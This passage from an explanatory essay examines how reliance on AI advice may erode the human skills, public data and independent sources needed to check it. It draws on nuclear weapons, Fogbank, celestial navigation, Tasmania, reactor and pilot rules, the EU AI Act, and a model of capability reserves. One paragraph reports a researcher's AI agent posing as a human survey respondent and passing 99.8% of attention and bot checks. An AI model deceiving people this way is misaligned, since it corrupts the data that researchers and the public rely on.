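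A real profession could also reduce the shortfall. Persuading people to delay retirement by five years would cut it from 42% to 25% at year 35. The profession could recruit experienced people from related fields, or use AI to teach faster, as some of the trials with students suggest is possible. It might also need fewer checkers if AI makes each one more productive. However, the illustration assumes that everyone who works for ten years learns to check, which the never-skilling evidence puts in doubt.

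### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Programmers who don't trust a chatbot's answer can look for one that other programmers have tried and criticised. For years the obvious place to look was Stack Overflow, a public website where people post programming questions and vote on the answers. Its answers are a good example of the general knowledge that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, which people produce as a by-product of solving their own problems.

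Kallel and El Louadi describe research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow had already been getting fewer questions for some years. The researchers compared the site with similar ones, including some used mainly where access to ChatGPT was restricted, so their estimate excludes much of the decline that would have happened anyway. The number of questions has continued to fall since.

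Not all of the lost questions were trivial. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back about as much as new ones, and that votes on the remaining posts changed little. The votes would have changed more if only weak questions had disappeared. This is some of the clearest evidence that AI has reduced a public record people could use for checking.

Kallel and El Louadi caution that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. For someone checking an answer, that may be nearly as bad as losing it, because a programmer can't search a stranger's conversation with a chatbot, and nobody else has voted on whether the answer worked. Programming is one of the subjects that least needs such a record, because a programmer can run the code. There is no comparable measurement for medicine or law.

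The number of active volunteers on the English Wikipedia peaked in 2007 and fell by more than a third over about the next six years, long before chatbots. Researchers attribute much of this decline to stricter rules and automated tools that drove away newcomers. AI therefore did not cause most of the fall between 2007 and today.

AI may be affecting Wikipedia's readers more than its writers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that visits by people had fallen by about 8% in a year. It said that search engines and chatbots increasingly answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's own text. It worries that people who never visit will never become editors. That is plausible, but the fall in visits doesn't show that contributions have fallen, and many of the missing visitors only wanted to look up a date or a spelling.

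### Official statistics

Official statistics matter more than either website for checking advice about the economy. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could tell that their payroll data on hiring might exaggerate the problem only because the Census Bureau runs a separate survey. That survey was also flawed, because the bureau had changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weight it gives each respondent. When the researchers counted respondents without the weights, the survey's gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points. To settle a disagreement like this, someone has to understand how both sets of figures were made.

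Governments are finding such surveys harder to run. In the US, about 90% of households answered the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate in the early 2010s, and fewer than 70% did by 2025. In Britain, nearly half of households answered the equivalent survey in 2013, and fewer than one in five did by late 2023, when the Office for National Statistics stopped publishing some of the survey's main results for several months because it no longer trusted them.

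A low response rate leaves more room for error in a survey, though the result may still be accurate. Suppose 4% of the people who answer are unemployed, compared with 6% of those who don't. The survey shows 4% however many people answer, but the true rate is 4.2% if 90% answer and 5.6% if only 20% do. Statisticians can correct for known differences between the two groups, such as age and region, but not for unknown ones.

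AI has had little to do with these problems so far. Survey response rates were falling years before ChatGPT, as people stopped answering calls from unknown numbers and the pandemic halted home visits. Politicians decide how much funding statistical agencies get. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices for its inflation index in three cities because it lacked resources. It fills such gaps with estimates based on other prices.

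AI could make these losses look acceptable. A model that predicts the missing answers costs much less than sending interviewers to people's homes, and might be accurate for years. But only a survey could show whether it was still accurate, and the better the model seemed, the harder it would be to justify paying for one.

### AI text in supposedly independent sources

A source can also survive but stop being independent, and here AI is clearly the cause. In 2023, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, paid online workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that at least a third of the workers had used a language model. Companies and academics often hire such workers because they want human judgements, sometimes to test an AI system against them.

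Reference works have the same problem. Researchers at Princeton estimated that AI had written a substantial part of about 5% of the new articles on English Wikipedia in August 2024. They set their detectors to wrongly flag only about 1% of articles written before ChatGPT. The share across all of Wikipedia was much smaller, because the estimate covered only new articles, many of them obscure, and editors delete a lot of the bad ones.

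A web page that confirms a chatbot's date for a battle is very weak evidence if the page's author got the date from the same chatbot. A historian's page looks the same, so contamination makes genuine sources less valuable too.

Online opinion polls may be the most exposed to AI posing as respondents. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answered surveys as if it were a person, and it passed 99.8% of the questions meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. His test showed that this kind of cheating is possible, but didn't measure how common it is. The big government surveys are better protected because they sample addresses at random and interviewers usually speak to someone who lives there. That protection is a reason to value these surveys more as they get harder to run.

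### Why counting reviewers isn't enough

Peer review, in which researchers check each other's papers before publication, is probably the largest organised system for checking expert claims, and it is under strain. At ICLR, one of the main AI conferences, senior researchers called area chairs each oversee the reviews for a group of papers and recommend which to accept. Submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 in 2024 to 14.1 in 2025. If each chair spent the same total time in both years, each paper got about 18% less of their time in 2025.

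AI tools may have contributed by making papers quicker to write, but submissions to AI conferences had been growing fast for a decade because the field was booming. The ratio doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether the chairs became worse at catching mistakes, since they may have worked longer hours or spent less time on obviously bad papers. If the conference had kept the ratio at 11.6 by appointing less experienced chairs, the figures would have shown no strain.

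In a trial published in 2008, the medical journal *BMJ* sent about 600 of its reviewers papers that each had nine major errors planted in them. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three per paper, and a short training course made little difference. Peer review was therefore missing most serious errors long before chatbots, and today's reviewers should be compared with that record rather than with a perfect reviewer.

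Adding reviewers helps only if they find different errors. Suppose three reviewers each independently find 30% of the errors in a paper. Together they catch about 66% (1 − 0.7³), though real reviewers would catch fewer because they tend to miss the same difficult errors. Now suppose all three give the paper to the same chatbot, which finds 50% of the errors, and pass on what it says. Each reviewer reports more errors than before, but together they catch only 50%. An editor who counted the reviewers or graded each report separately would not notice the loss, because there would still be three reviewers and each report would have improved.

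Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had fully written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. Detectors make mistakes, and even when one correctly flags a review, readers can't tell from the published text whether the reviewer read the paper carefully and used AI only to write up their opinions or just uploaded the paper.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a similar mistake, which it calls capability masking. Managers see plausible output and conclude that they no longer need the people who could produce or judge it. The argument is theoretical and mostly about software firms, but it fits peer review well. A fluent two-page report used to be fairly good evidence that a competent person had spent several hours with a paper. Now a reviewer can produce one with a chatbot in a minute. To find out how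 much checking its reviewers can still do, a conference would have to plant errors in papers, as the *BMJ* did, and see who finds them without a chatbot.

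## Past cases of skills that were lost, and what recovery took

No profession has yet lost the ability to check AI advice and then tried to regain it. Conference organisers who planted errors in papers and found that their reviewers could no longer catch them would therefore have no direct precedent for how long the skill would take to restore. The accountants whose firm dropped its software regained their skill, but it was for a routine task that others were still doing. Cases from nuclear weapons, navigation by the stars and prehistoric toolmaking are harder tests of whether a lost skill can be recovered.

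### Building a bomb from a diagram

If people could write a skill down completely, losing everyone who had it to retirement wouldn't matter much, because others could follow the instructions. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi tested this idea on nuclear weapons in a 1995 study, reprinted as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed dozens of current and retired staff at US weapons laboratories and compared the histories of countries that built a bomb.

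The Soviet Union came closest to working from instructions alone. In 1945 its scientists received a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had helped design it and was spying for the Soviets. Copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the original project, and they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Much of the trouble was practical, such as casting large blocks of explosive without flaws.

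Besides documents, Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and some of them wrote a manual from memory. Copying the bomb took five years. No one in the group had worked on every part of the bomb, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't dissolve or react with.

These dates are only rough evidence about skill, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The first bomb also seems to have worked in every country that tested one, including countries with no experienced designers to learn from. So the documents didn't save the Soviet Union much time, but a determined government could rebuild the skill without a teacher.

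American nuclear weapons designers said a newcomer needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a secret textbook on weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much their work depended on experience. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that it depended on experience.

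### When the tests stopped

The same interviews describe what may be the closest historical parallel to losing the ability to check AI advice. Designers use computer programs to predict how a weapon will behave, but the programs leave out some of the physics. Designers used to check the predictions independently by exploding a weapon and measuring the result. Even in the 1980s, they thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured energy was within 25% of it.

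In 1958 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years. Older designers recalled that people came to rely on and trust their computer programs more, especially once some senior staff had left. One said that people started to believe the programs were "absolutely true". After testing resumed, designers began to doubt how well the programs modelled the decay of tritium, a radioactive gas used in many weapons. A test then showed that they had severely underestimated its effects, which cast doubt on many weapons already in the arsenal.

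This is some of the only evidence that weaker checking leads to more reliance, which would make a decline in checking reinforce itself. The designers' trust in the programs grew when the outside check disappeared, although no evidence justified it. The evidence is weak because it consists of memories from some 30 years later, and because the designers had to rely on the programs more once they couldn't test. But the moratorium does show how quickly very capable people can become overconfident. The designers could correct the mistake because the country still had working test sites and people who knew how to use them.

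By the time MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, the United States had stopped testing again. At a meeting of 22 leading current and former Los Alamos staff in 1993, one predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". The laboratory now has a research centre dedicated to preserving weapons knowledge and new ways of teaching it to staff, according to an issue of its magazine on the subject (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

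### Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The United States made it in the 1980s and closed the plant in the 1990s. In 2000 it began a programme to refurbish the warheads, which required more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's auditors, the agency responsible had kept few records of the process, almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

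The agency recognised the problem in 2000. It planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant meanwhile, and consider an easier substitute. But it soon dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" are often wrong.

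The new plant opened about a year late, and the agency cut back the pilot experiments to pay for other programmes. In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve the problems in time, and the first warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

The cause was an impurity, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which draws on an article from Los Alamos. Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, explains that the original process needed a substance that modern cleaning methods had removed from the ingredients. The first makers apparently didn't know the substance mattered. If so, they couldn't have written down the missing step, and even a complete set of their instructions might have led to the same failure.

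The problems cost $69 million more than planned. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited. The overrun was about 2% of the refurbishment programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank, argues that the audit shows bad management, not a shortage of expertise. The audit partly supports this, because the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the first warhead. But the two explanations are compatible. The agency needed years of practice because it had lost the knowledge, and its managers used up half of that time. In answers published by the Center, the agency said that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

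The United States fully recovered the ability to make Fogbank about eight years after it decided to. It could do so partly because it could still tell good Fogbank from bad. People who lose the ability to check AI advice would be in a worse position, because they couldn't easily tell whether their efforts to regain it were working.

### Navigating by the stars

A navigator with a sextant measures how high the sun or a star stands above the horizon, notes the exact time, and works out the ship's position from tables. A skilled navigator can get within about a mile and a half, while GPS is accurate to within feet. But the method needs no satellites and nobody can hack it, so it provides an independent check on the ship's electronics.

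The Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015) reports that the US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 1998, and that the Navy ended all such training in the fleet in 2006. Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's own account, says that the academy dropped it in 2006. The dates may differ because some lessons continued after the full course ended. The loss was known from the start, because the Navy chose to end the training and older navigators objected at once.

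As it grew more worried about cyberattacks, the Navy restored celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011, after a five-year gap, and the Naval Academy resumed lessons in 2015. Recovery was easy because so little had been lost. The academy had kept its sextants, and its sailing team still navigated by the stars in an ocean race. A standard textbook was in its 15th edition. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, and one of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy.

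None of these accounts gives a cost, but it can't have been high. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, reports that the Navy's school for ships' officers in Rhode Island teaches the full subject of celestial navigation, including practice with a sextant, in 26 hours. Officers would presumably need regular practice afterward to keep the skill.

The course the Navy restored at its academy gives students three hours on the principles of star navigation and doesn't teach them to use a sextant, which is less than the headlines suggested. Counting every graduate of the course as a trained navigator would greatly overestimate how many could find their position if GPS failed.

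Waiting longer would probably have made recovery harder. A retired Navy captain founded a society in the early 1980s to keep celestial navigation alive. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but closed in 2002. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," the founder, then 88, told the Los Angeles Times.

### Tasmania and the number of learners

A rich country that knew what it had lost recovered Fogbank and star navigation. Tasmania is the best-known case of a loss that may have lasted for thousands of years. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians then gradually lost several useful skills.

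Bone tools provide the clearest evidence. At one site in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. The Tasmanians probably also lost the ability to make warm fitted clothing, for which they may have used the bone tools. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland opposite had almost all of these and hundreds more.

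Henrich explains the losses with a model in which each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short. The typical shortfall is α, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. Learners' results also vary, by an amount β, so a lucky few may match or surpass the person they copied, and the next generation then copies the best of them. The average skill changes each generation by

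−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, ln is the natural logarithm, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed shape of the variation. A larger group has more chances of producing someone exceptional, which makes improvement more likely.

Skill holds steady when the two parts of the formula cancel out. Setting the change to zero gives ln N = α/β − 0.577, so the critical number of learners is

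N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The skill improves above this number of learners and declines below it. The critical number is about 616 if α is 7 times β and about 1,674 if α is 8 times β, so a skill that is only slightly harder to copy needs nearly three times as many learners. The table shows what happens to both skills if the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
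|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.5β |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 people learning any one skill, based on a population of about 4,000 when Europeans arrived. With that many learners, the easier skill in the table would keep improving while the harder one declined. This fits the archaeological record, in which the island's stone tools became somewhat finer and its bone tools vanished.

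The model implies that a cut in recruitment to a modern profession matters most for skills already near their critical number. Halving the number of learners always reduces the change per generation by about 0.7β. A skill that was improving quickly would still improve, but one that was barely holding steady would start to decline.

### Objections to the Tasmanian case

Nobody has measured α or β for any of these skills, so the critical numbers are only illustrations. Vaesen points out in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how selectively they choose whom to copy.

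Henrich's result depends heavily on both assumptions. His formula uses a lopsided curve on which exceptionally good results are fairly common. With a bell curve that has the same average and spread, the critical number for the easier skill rises from 616 to roughly two million. If learners copied someone at random instead of the best person, a hard skill would decline in a population of any size.

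Many people learn mainly from their parents, who are seldom the best in the group. Henrich calculates that this slows the change without affecting the critical number. But the calculation implies that children copy their parents with no loss of skill on average. If children end up less skilled than their parents, it takes more learners to maintain the skill.

The archaeology is also in dispute. Read (2012) argues that data from Tasmania and data on fishing tools in Oceania don't support the model. A rival view is that people make complicated tools where failing to catch food would be most dangerous, whatever the size of the group. Other researchers think the Tasmanians gave up some practices because they were no longer worth the effort. Fishing, for example, may have been less rewarding than hunting seals. Some doubt that the Tasmanians ever fished, because the old fish bones could have come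 from the stomachs of seals they butchered.

Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate and used bows, nets, barbed spears, bone tools and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north, as the model predicts. This is a good answer to the claim that such tools are useless in a cold, wet place, but it is only one comparison.

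Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a society can lose a skill it still needs and fail to recover it, but the model describes a plausible way for this to happen without anyone making a bad decision. The model probably applies less to a profession with textbooks, video and examinations, which help learners copy more accurately and learn from people they have never met.

### What made recovery fast or slow

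| Case | When people noticed the loss | What survived | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Partly by 2000, fully after bad batches in 2007 | A few records, a pilot plant, ways to test the product | About eight years, $69 million over budget |
| Star navigation | At once | Sextants, textbooks, teachers at another academy | Training resumed after five years, with short courses |
| Tasmanian bone tools | Unknown | Nothing written | None in about 3,500 years |

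These cases can't show how often lost skills come back, because people write about dramatic losses and expensive recoveries, while a firm that retrains its staff in a month leaves no record. The cases also leave out skills that nobody missed, so we don't know how hard those would be to recover.

Living teachers seem to have made the biggest difference. The Navy could borrow an instructor's materials, while the Fogbank team had to rediscover a step that the original makers hadn't known about. Documents helped in both cases but worked much better alongside someone still practising the skill. A society that kept a skill in only one place could probably restore it elsewhere within a few years, if training new people didn't take long and the remaining experts had time to teach.

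AI could make lost skills harder to recover by affecting every institution at once. The Naval Academy could turn to the Merchant Marine Academy for help because the latter had kept teaching celestial navigation. If every hospital in a country adopts similar AI systems in the same decade, there may be no hospital left where doctors still work without them.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, asks how a country could make the loss of nuclear weapons as permanent as possible. The answer is to take apart a whole system, including its materials, skills, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. This suggests that skills may be recoverable if they decline while everything around them survives. Reliance on AI advice could make recovery harder because it could weaken experts' skills, the training of newcomers and independent data sources at the same time.

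People also have to notice that they need the skill back. A ship's crew knows when its GPS screen goes blank, and the Fogbank team knew its batches were faulty. But AI advice can have a silent failure, an error or decline in quality with no sign to users. The weapons designers of 1958 to 1961 were in a similar position, and they had no reason to rebuild a check they didn't think they needed.

### Relearning with help from AI

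AI could make lost skills easier to recover. A system that had read every surviving record of a process could answer a trainee's questions at any hour, suggest experiments and point out gaps in the records. The customer-service workers who kept their speed when their AI system was down show that people can learn from such a system's suggestions. Computers have already made one part of weapons work much easier to repeat, because they now run calculations that once took a room full of people.

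Iraq's attempt to build a bomb suggests that such help has limits. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Iraq searched the published literature thoroughly and acquired relevant computer programs, furnaces and high-speed cameras. It still had no bomb by 1991, about 15 years after it began. An Israeli air raid had destroyed its route to plutonium, but Iraq also lacked skilled people. An AI tutor could explain far more than those programs did, but it might be no better at supplying knowledge that nobody recorded, such as the importance of an impurity.

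Any help AI gave with retraining would also need checking. If the AI system that doctors are supposed to check also retrained them to read scans, they might pick up its mistakes and still finish the course feeling competent.

A trainee can avoid this trap if they have another way to find out the right answer. An officer learning to use a sextant can compare each result with GPS, whose accuracy surveyors have established independently. Weapons designers don't use a new program until it can reproduce the results of past nuclear tests. Doctors could practise on old scans of patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed by surgery or biopsy. But old cases only help with the kinds of error that appear in them. For a new disease or a new kind of scanner, someone would have to collect fresh cases and establish the right answers without relying on the AI.

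## How much independent capability to keep

Rebuilding a skill can take years, so a few industries make people keep practising. Their rules are a starting point for deciding how much checking capacity to keep, although the people who wrote them weren't thinking about AI advice.

### Practice rules for reactors and aircraft

*Subpart F—Licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires operators of US nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. Operators who fall short can't resume their duties until they have worked 40 hours under supervision and toured the whole plant.

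Operators must also pass an operating test every year, because the number of shifts they work doesn't show how well they would cope in an emergency. In the standard retraining programme, they rehearse every year for problems such as a loss of coolant, and at least every two years for faults in the automatic controls and measuring instruments. They can do much of this on a simulator.

Airline pilots have a simpler rule. *Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires at least three takeoffs and landings, in the air or in a simulator, in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Pilots who fall short must make three under supervision, with a simulated engine failure during one takeoff. The rule doesn't specify how much of each landing the pilot must fly by hand. It also doesn't cover mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, which gave pilots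 more trouble than hand control in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues.

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 auditors at the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA hadn't checked whether airlines had done so and had no way to find out how often pilots flew by hand. In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, the auditors cite an FAA estimate that pilots use automation 90% of the time in flight.

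The auditors also looked at pilot monitoring, which means watching the aircraft's path, its automation and the other pilot for mistakes. This is probably the cockpit task most like checking AI advice. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned it, and FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening to what pilots call out to each other. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots notice a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the flight path. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) now covers both manual flying and monitoring, but its guidance is not binding.

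British nuclear regulation has a duty closer to checking advice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a company that runs a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for the work it buys from contractors. The company must employ people who can specify the work and judge whether the contractor has done it properly. The company decides which posts and skills this takes, and has to justify any cuts. A hospital could likewise be an intelligent customer for AI advice. But the duty sets no general number of staff or hours of practice, so it works only if inspectors can tell whether a company's experts are good enough.

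### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that rank job applicants and some that form part of medical devices. *Article 14* (on the European Commission's website) requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the systems. *Article 26* (on the same website) requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

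Neither article requires anyone to maintain that competence or test it without the AI. A hospital could probably comply by appointing a doctor who was excellent at reading scans in 2027 and hasn't read one without AI since. The stop button has a similar weakness, because people may have to do the work themselves once someone presses it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight.

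These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

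The same regulation weakened a more general duty to teach staff about AI. Employers must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. However, the Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could recommend regular unaided tests. The World Economic Forum article on oversight calls on employers to provide structured practice without AI, but doesn't suggest how much.

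### Why a better AI check can leave a weaker reserve

A capability reserve is the checking capacity an organisation keeps for times when its usual AI check fails or can't be trusted. Gan and Gan model how large a reserve an organisation would choose. In their model, staff look for a particular kind of error with help from an automated checker, as when programmers review changes to important software. Staff lose 15% of their skill each period unless they replace it by doing some of the work by hand or by training separately, both of which cost money.

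The organisation knows all this and bears the full cost of every error it misses. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost. The table shows the result for three automated checkers, after each has worked for a long time. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
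|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker catches nearly all errors while the checker works, but only slightly more than one in five when it fails. Its staff have stopped routine practice and do only a little training. People with no special training would catch about 13% of the errors, so the staff have little skill in reserve.

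This happens because extra skill is worth less when the checker is good. In the model, when staff with 2 units of skill gain one more, they catch 12 more errors in every 100 with no checker, and between 7 and 8 more with the weak checker. With the strong checker, they catch about one more in every 800, because it leaves so few for them to find. An extra unit of skill costs the same in all three cases, so the organisation with the strong checker buys less of it.

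This can happen even when managers are neither complacent nor short-sighted. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. The organisation with the strong checker does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Each organisation's skill also settles at a stable level, so the model shows a weaker reserve but not a self-reinforcing decline.

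The fast recovery in the table is probably the least realistic part, because training in this version of the model improves performance in the next period. If the skill takes ten years to learn, as some weapons designers said theirs did, detection could stay poor for most of a decade.

The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools make skill more valuable, for instance by turning up evidence that only an expert can interpret. In the model, that can happen when the checker is weak and the organisation allows false alarms in fewer than about 2.3% of good cases. Even then, improving the checker reduces investment in skill if it already catches at least half the errors with only basic human help.

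### From a detection target to a starting reserve

Suppose a rule requires staff to catch 90% of a certain kind of error without the AI, while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of good cases. The limit on false alarms is necessary because staff could otherwise catch every error by flagging everything. Gan and Gan convert such a target into an amount of skill, using a standard measure of how well people can tell bad cases from good ones. Psychologists call it d′ ("d-prime"):

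d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good cases wrongly flagged)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.645. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Catching 90% of errors with 5% false alarms takes a d′ of 1.28 + 1.645, or about 2.93.
2. Independent sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared, so the target becomes 2.93², or about 8.56.
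3. In the illustration, people with no special training already supply 0.25, so practice and training must supply the other 8.31.

A 50% target needs only 2.46. Raising the target from 50% to 90% therefore takes more than three times as much skill.

The organisation also needs enough skill to last until new training takes effect. Suppose people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training begun when the checker fails starts to help four periods later. The organisation then has to make four decisions with the people it already has. If each decision needs 1 unit of skill, starting with 1 unit isn't enough, because skill will fall below that level before the training helps.

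| Decision after the checker fails | Skill if it starts with 1 unit | Skill if it starts with 1.372 units |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The general rule is

starting skill = required skill ÷ (share that survives each period)^(training lag − 1)

which gives 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372. With a ten-period lag, the organisation would need about 2.6 times the required skill.

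If these rates applied to the 90% target, the organisation would have to start with about 11.4 units (8.31 × 1.372). Its staff would then catch about 96% of errors when the checker failed and 90% by the fourth decision. If they started at exactly 90%, they would catch about 81% by then. So staff who only just meet the target in an annual test may not have enough reserve.

The requirement falls if trainees are already on their way. In the example, if new trainees add 0.1 units each period, starting with 1 unit is enough. It also falls if staff regain skill by working unaided during the failure, or if outside experts can arrive sooner. Gan and Gan invented the values for the loss rate and the lag to make the arithmetic clear. Nobody has measured either for a profession that checks AI advice.

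### Why expected cost and a detection floor give different answers

An organisation could keep the amount of independent capability that minimises its expected cost, which weights a rare disaster by its probability. Or it could set a detection floor, which requires people to be able to catch a stated share of errors without the AI, whatever the expected cost.

Suppose a reserve costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $30 million loss if the AI check failed. If failures happen once in 50 years, the reserve prevents $0.6 million in losses a year on average, so closing it minimises expected cost. If they happen once in 20 years, it prevents $1.5 million a year and is worth keeping. Ten years without a failure would hardly settle which rate is right, since the chance of that is about 82% at the first rate and 60% at the second. The main advantage of a detection floor is that it can be set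 without knowing how often failures happen.

A floor may also add less to costs than expected. Gan and Gan compare organisations that start with the same amount of skill, and test a floor that requires them always to be able to catch 50% of errors unaided. For an organisation with the strong checker, the floor raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15%. Without a floor, the cost is 1.203 with the medium checker and 1.835 with the weak one. The organisation could therefore adopt the floor and still keep most of what it gained from better technology. A 90% floor would raise the cost further.

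Floors on independent capability matter more when an organisation's errors harm others. In the illustration, an organisation that has the medium checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter of the skill it would keep if it bore all the harm. As a result, when the checker fails, the organisation catches 23% of errors instead of 50%. Making it liable for all the harm would close that gap, but an organisation with the strong checker would fall below a 50% floor even if it were fully liable.

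The length of failures also matters. An AI system that fails one day in five and one that fails one year in five are both available 80% of the time. In the model, when failures tend to last, skill is worth more than twice as much after a failure begins as it is while the checker works. The organisation therefore has the strongest reason to train people after a failure has begun, when training comes too late to help with the first decisions.

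### Testing the reserve with planted errors

An organisation can measure its reserve by planting known errors in otherwise correct cases and giving those cases to people who don't have the AI. Gan and Gan recommend testing the people alone, the people with the AI, and the AI alone on the same kind of cases. In their illustration, the medium checker would give the following results.

| Who checks the cases | Errors caught, with 5% false alarms | d′ squared |
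|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 2.71 |
| AI alone | 80% | 6.25 |
| People with the AI | 91% | 8.96 |

Here the people and the AI each contribute something, and 2.71 and 6.25 add up to 8.96. If people with the AI caught only 80%, the same as the AI alone, they would add nothing. They might be deferring to the AI or have no information that the AI lacks. Some shortfall could also arise because the AI gives only a pass or a fail, without a confidence level.

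Repeating the AI-only test each year on new cases can reveal failures that cause no outages or complaints. If the AI's score drops, it may no longer suit the work.

Small tests are imprecise. With 100 planted errors and 100 good cases, a measured detection rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 69%. Using 400 good cases narrows this range to between 38% and 62%. That is precise enough to show that staff are far short of a 90% target, but not to detect the loss of skill in a single period. A regulator could get a more precise estimate by giving the same test in many hospitals and combining the results.

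The cases also have to resemble the ones people would face in a real failure. If the AI fails because a new disease has appeared, a test on familiar diseases will overstate how well staff would do. Tests that use planted errors show only whether people catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Test-writers can reduce this problem by using mistakes that AI systems have actually made, but they can't eliminate it.

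Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check AI. Staff would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular tests without the AI, and work under supervision for a while if they fell short. The detection target would determine how much practice they needed, so a hospital whose doctors passed easily could ask for less.

### The case for letting some skills lapse

Practicing without AI can harm the people the practice is meant to protect. At the Veterans Health Administration, doctors using AI found adenomas in about five more patients in every hundred. If they turned it off for a tenth of their 240,000 yearly colonoscopies to stay in practice, they might miss adenomas in about 1,200 more people a year. Most of those growths would never become cancer, but some would.

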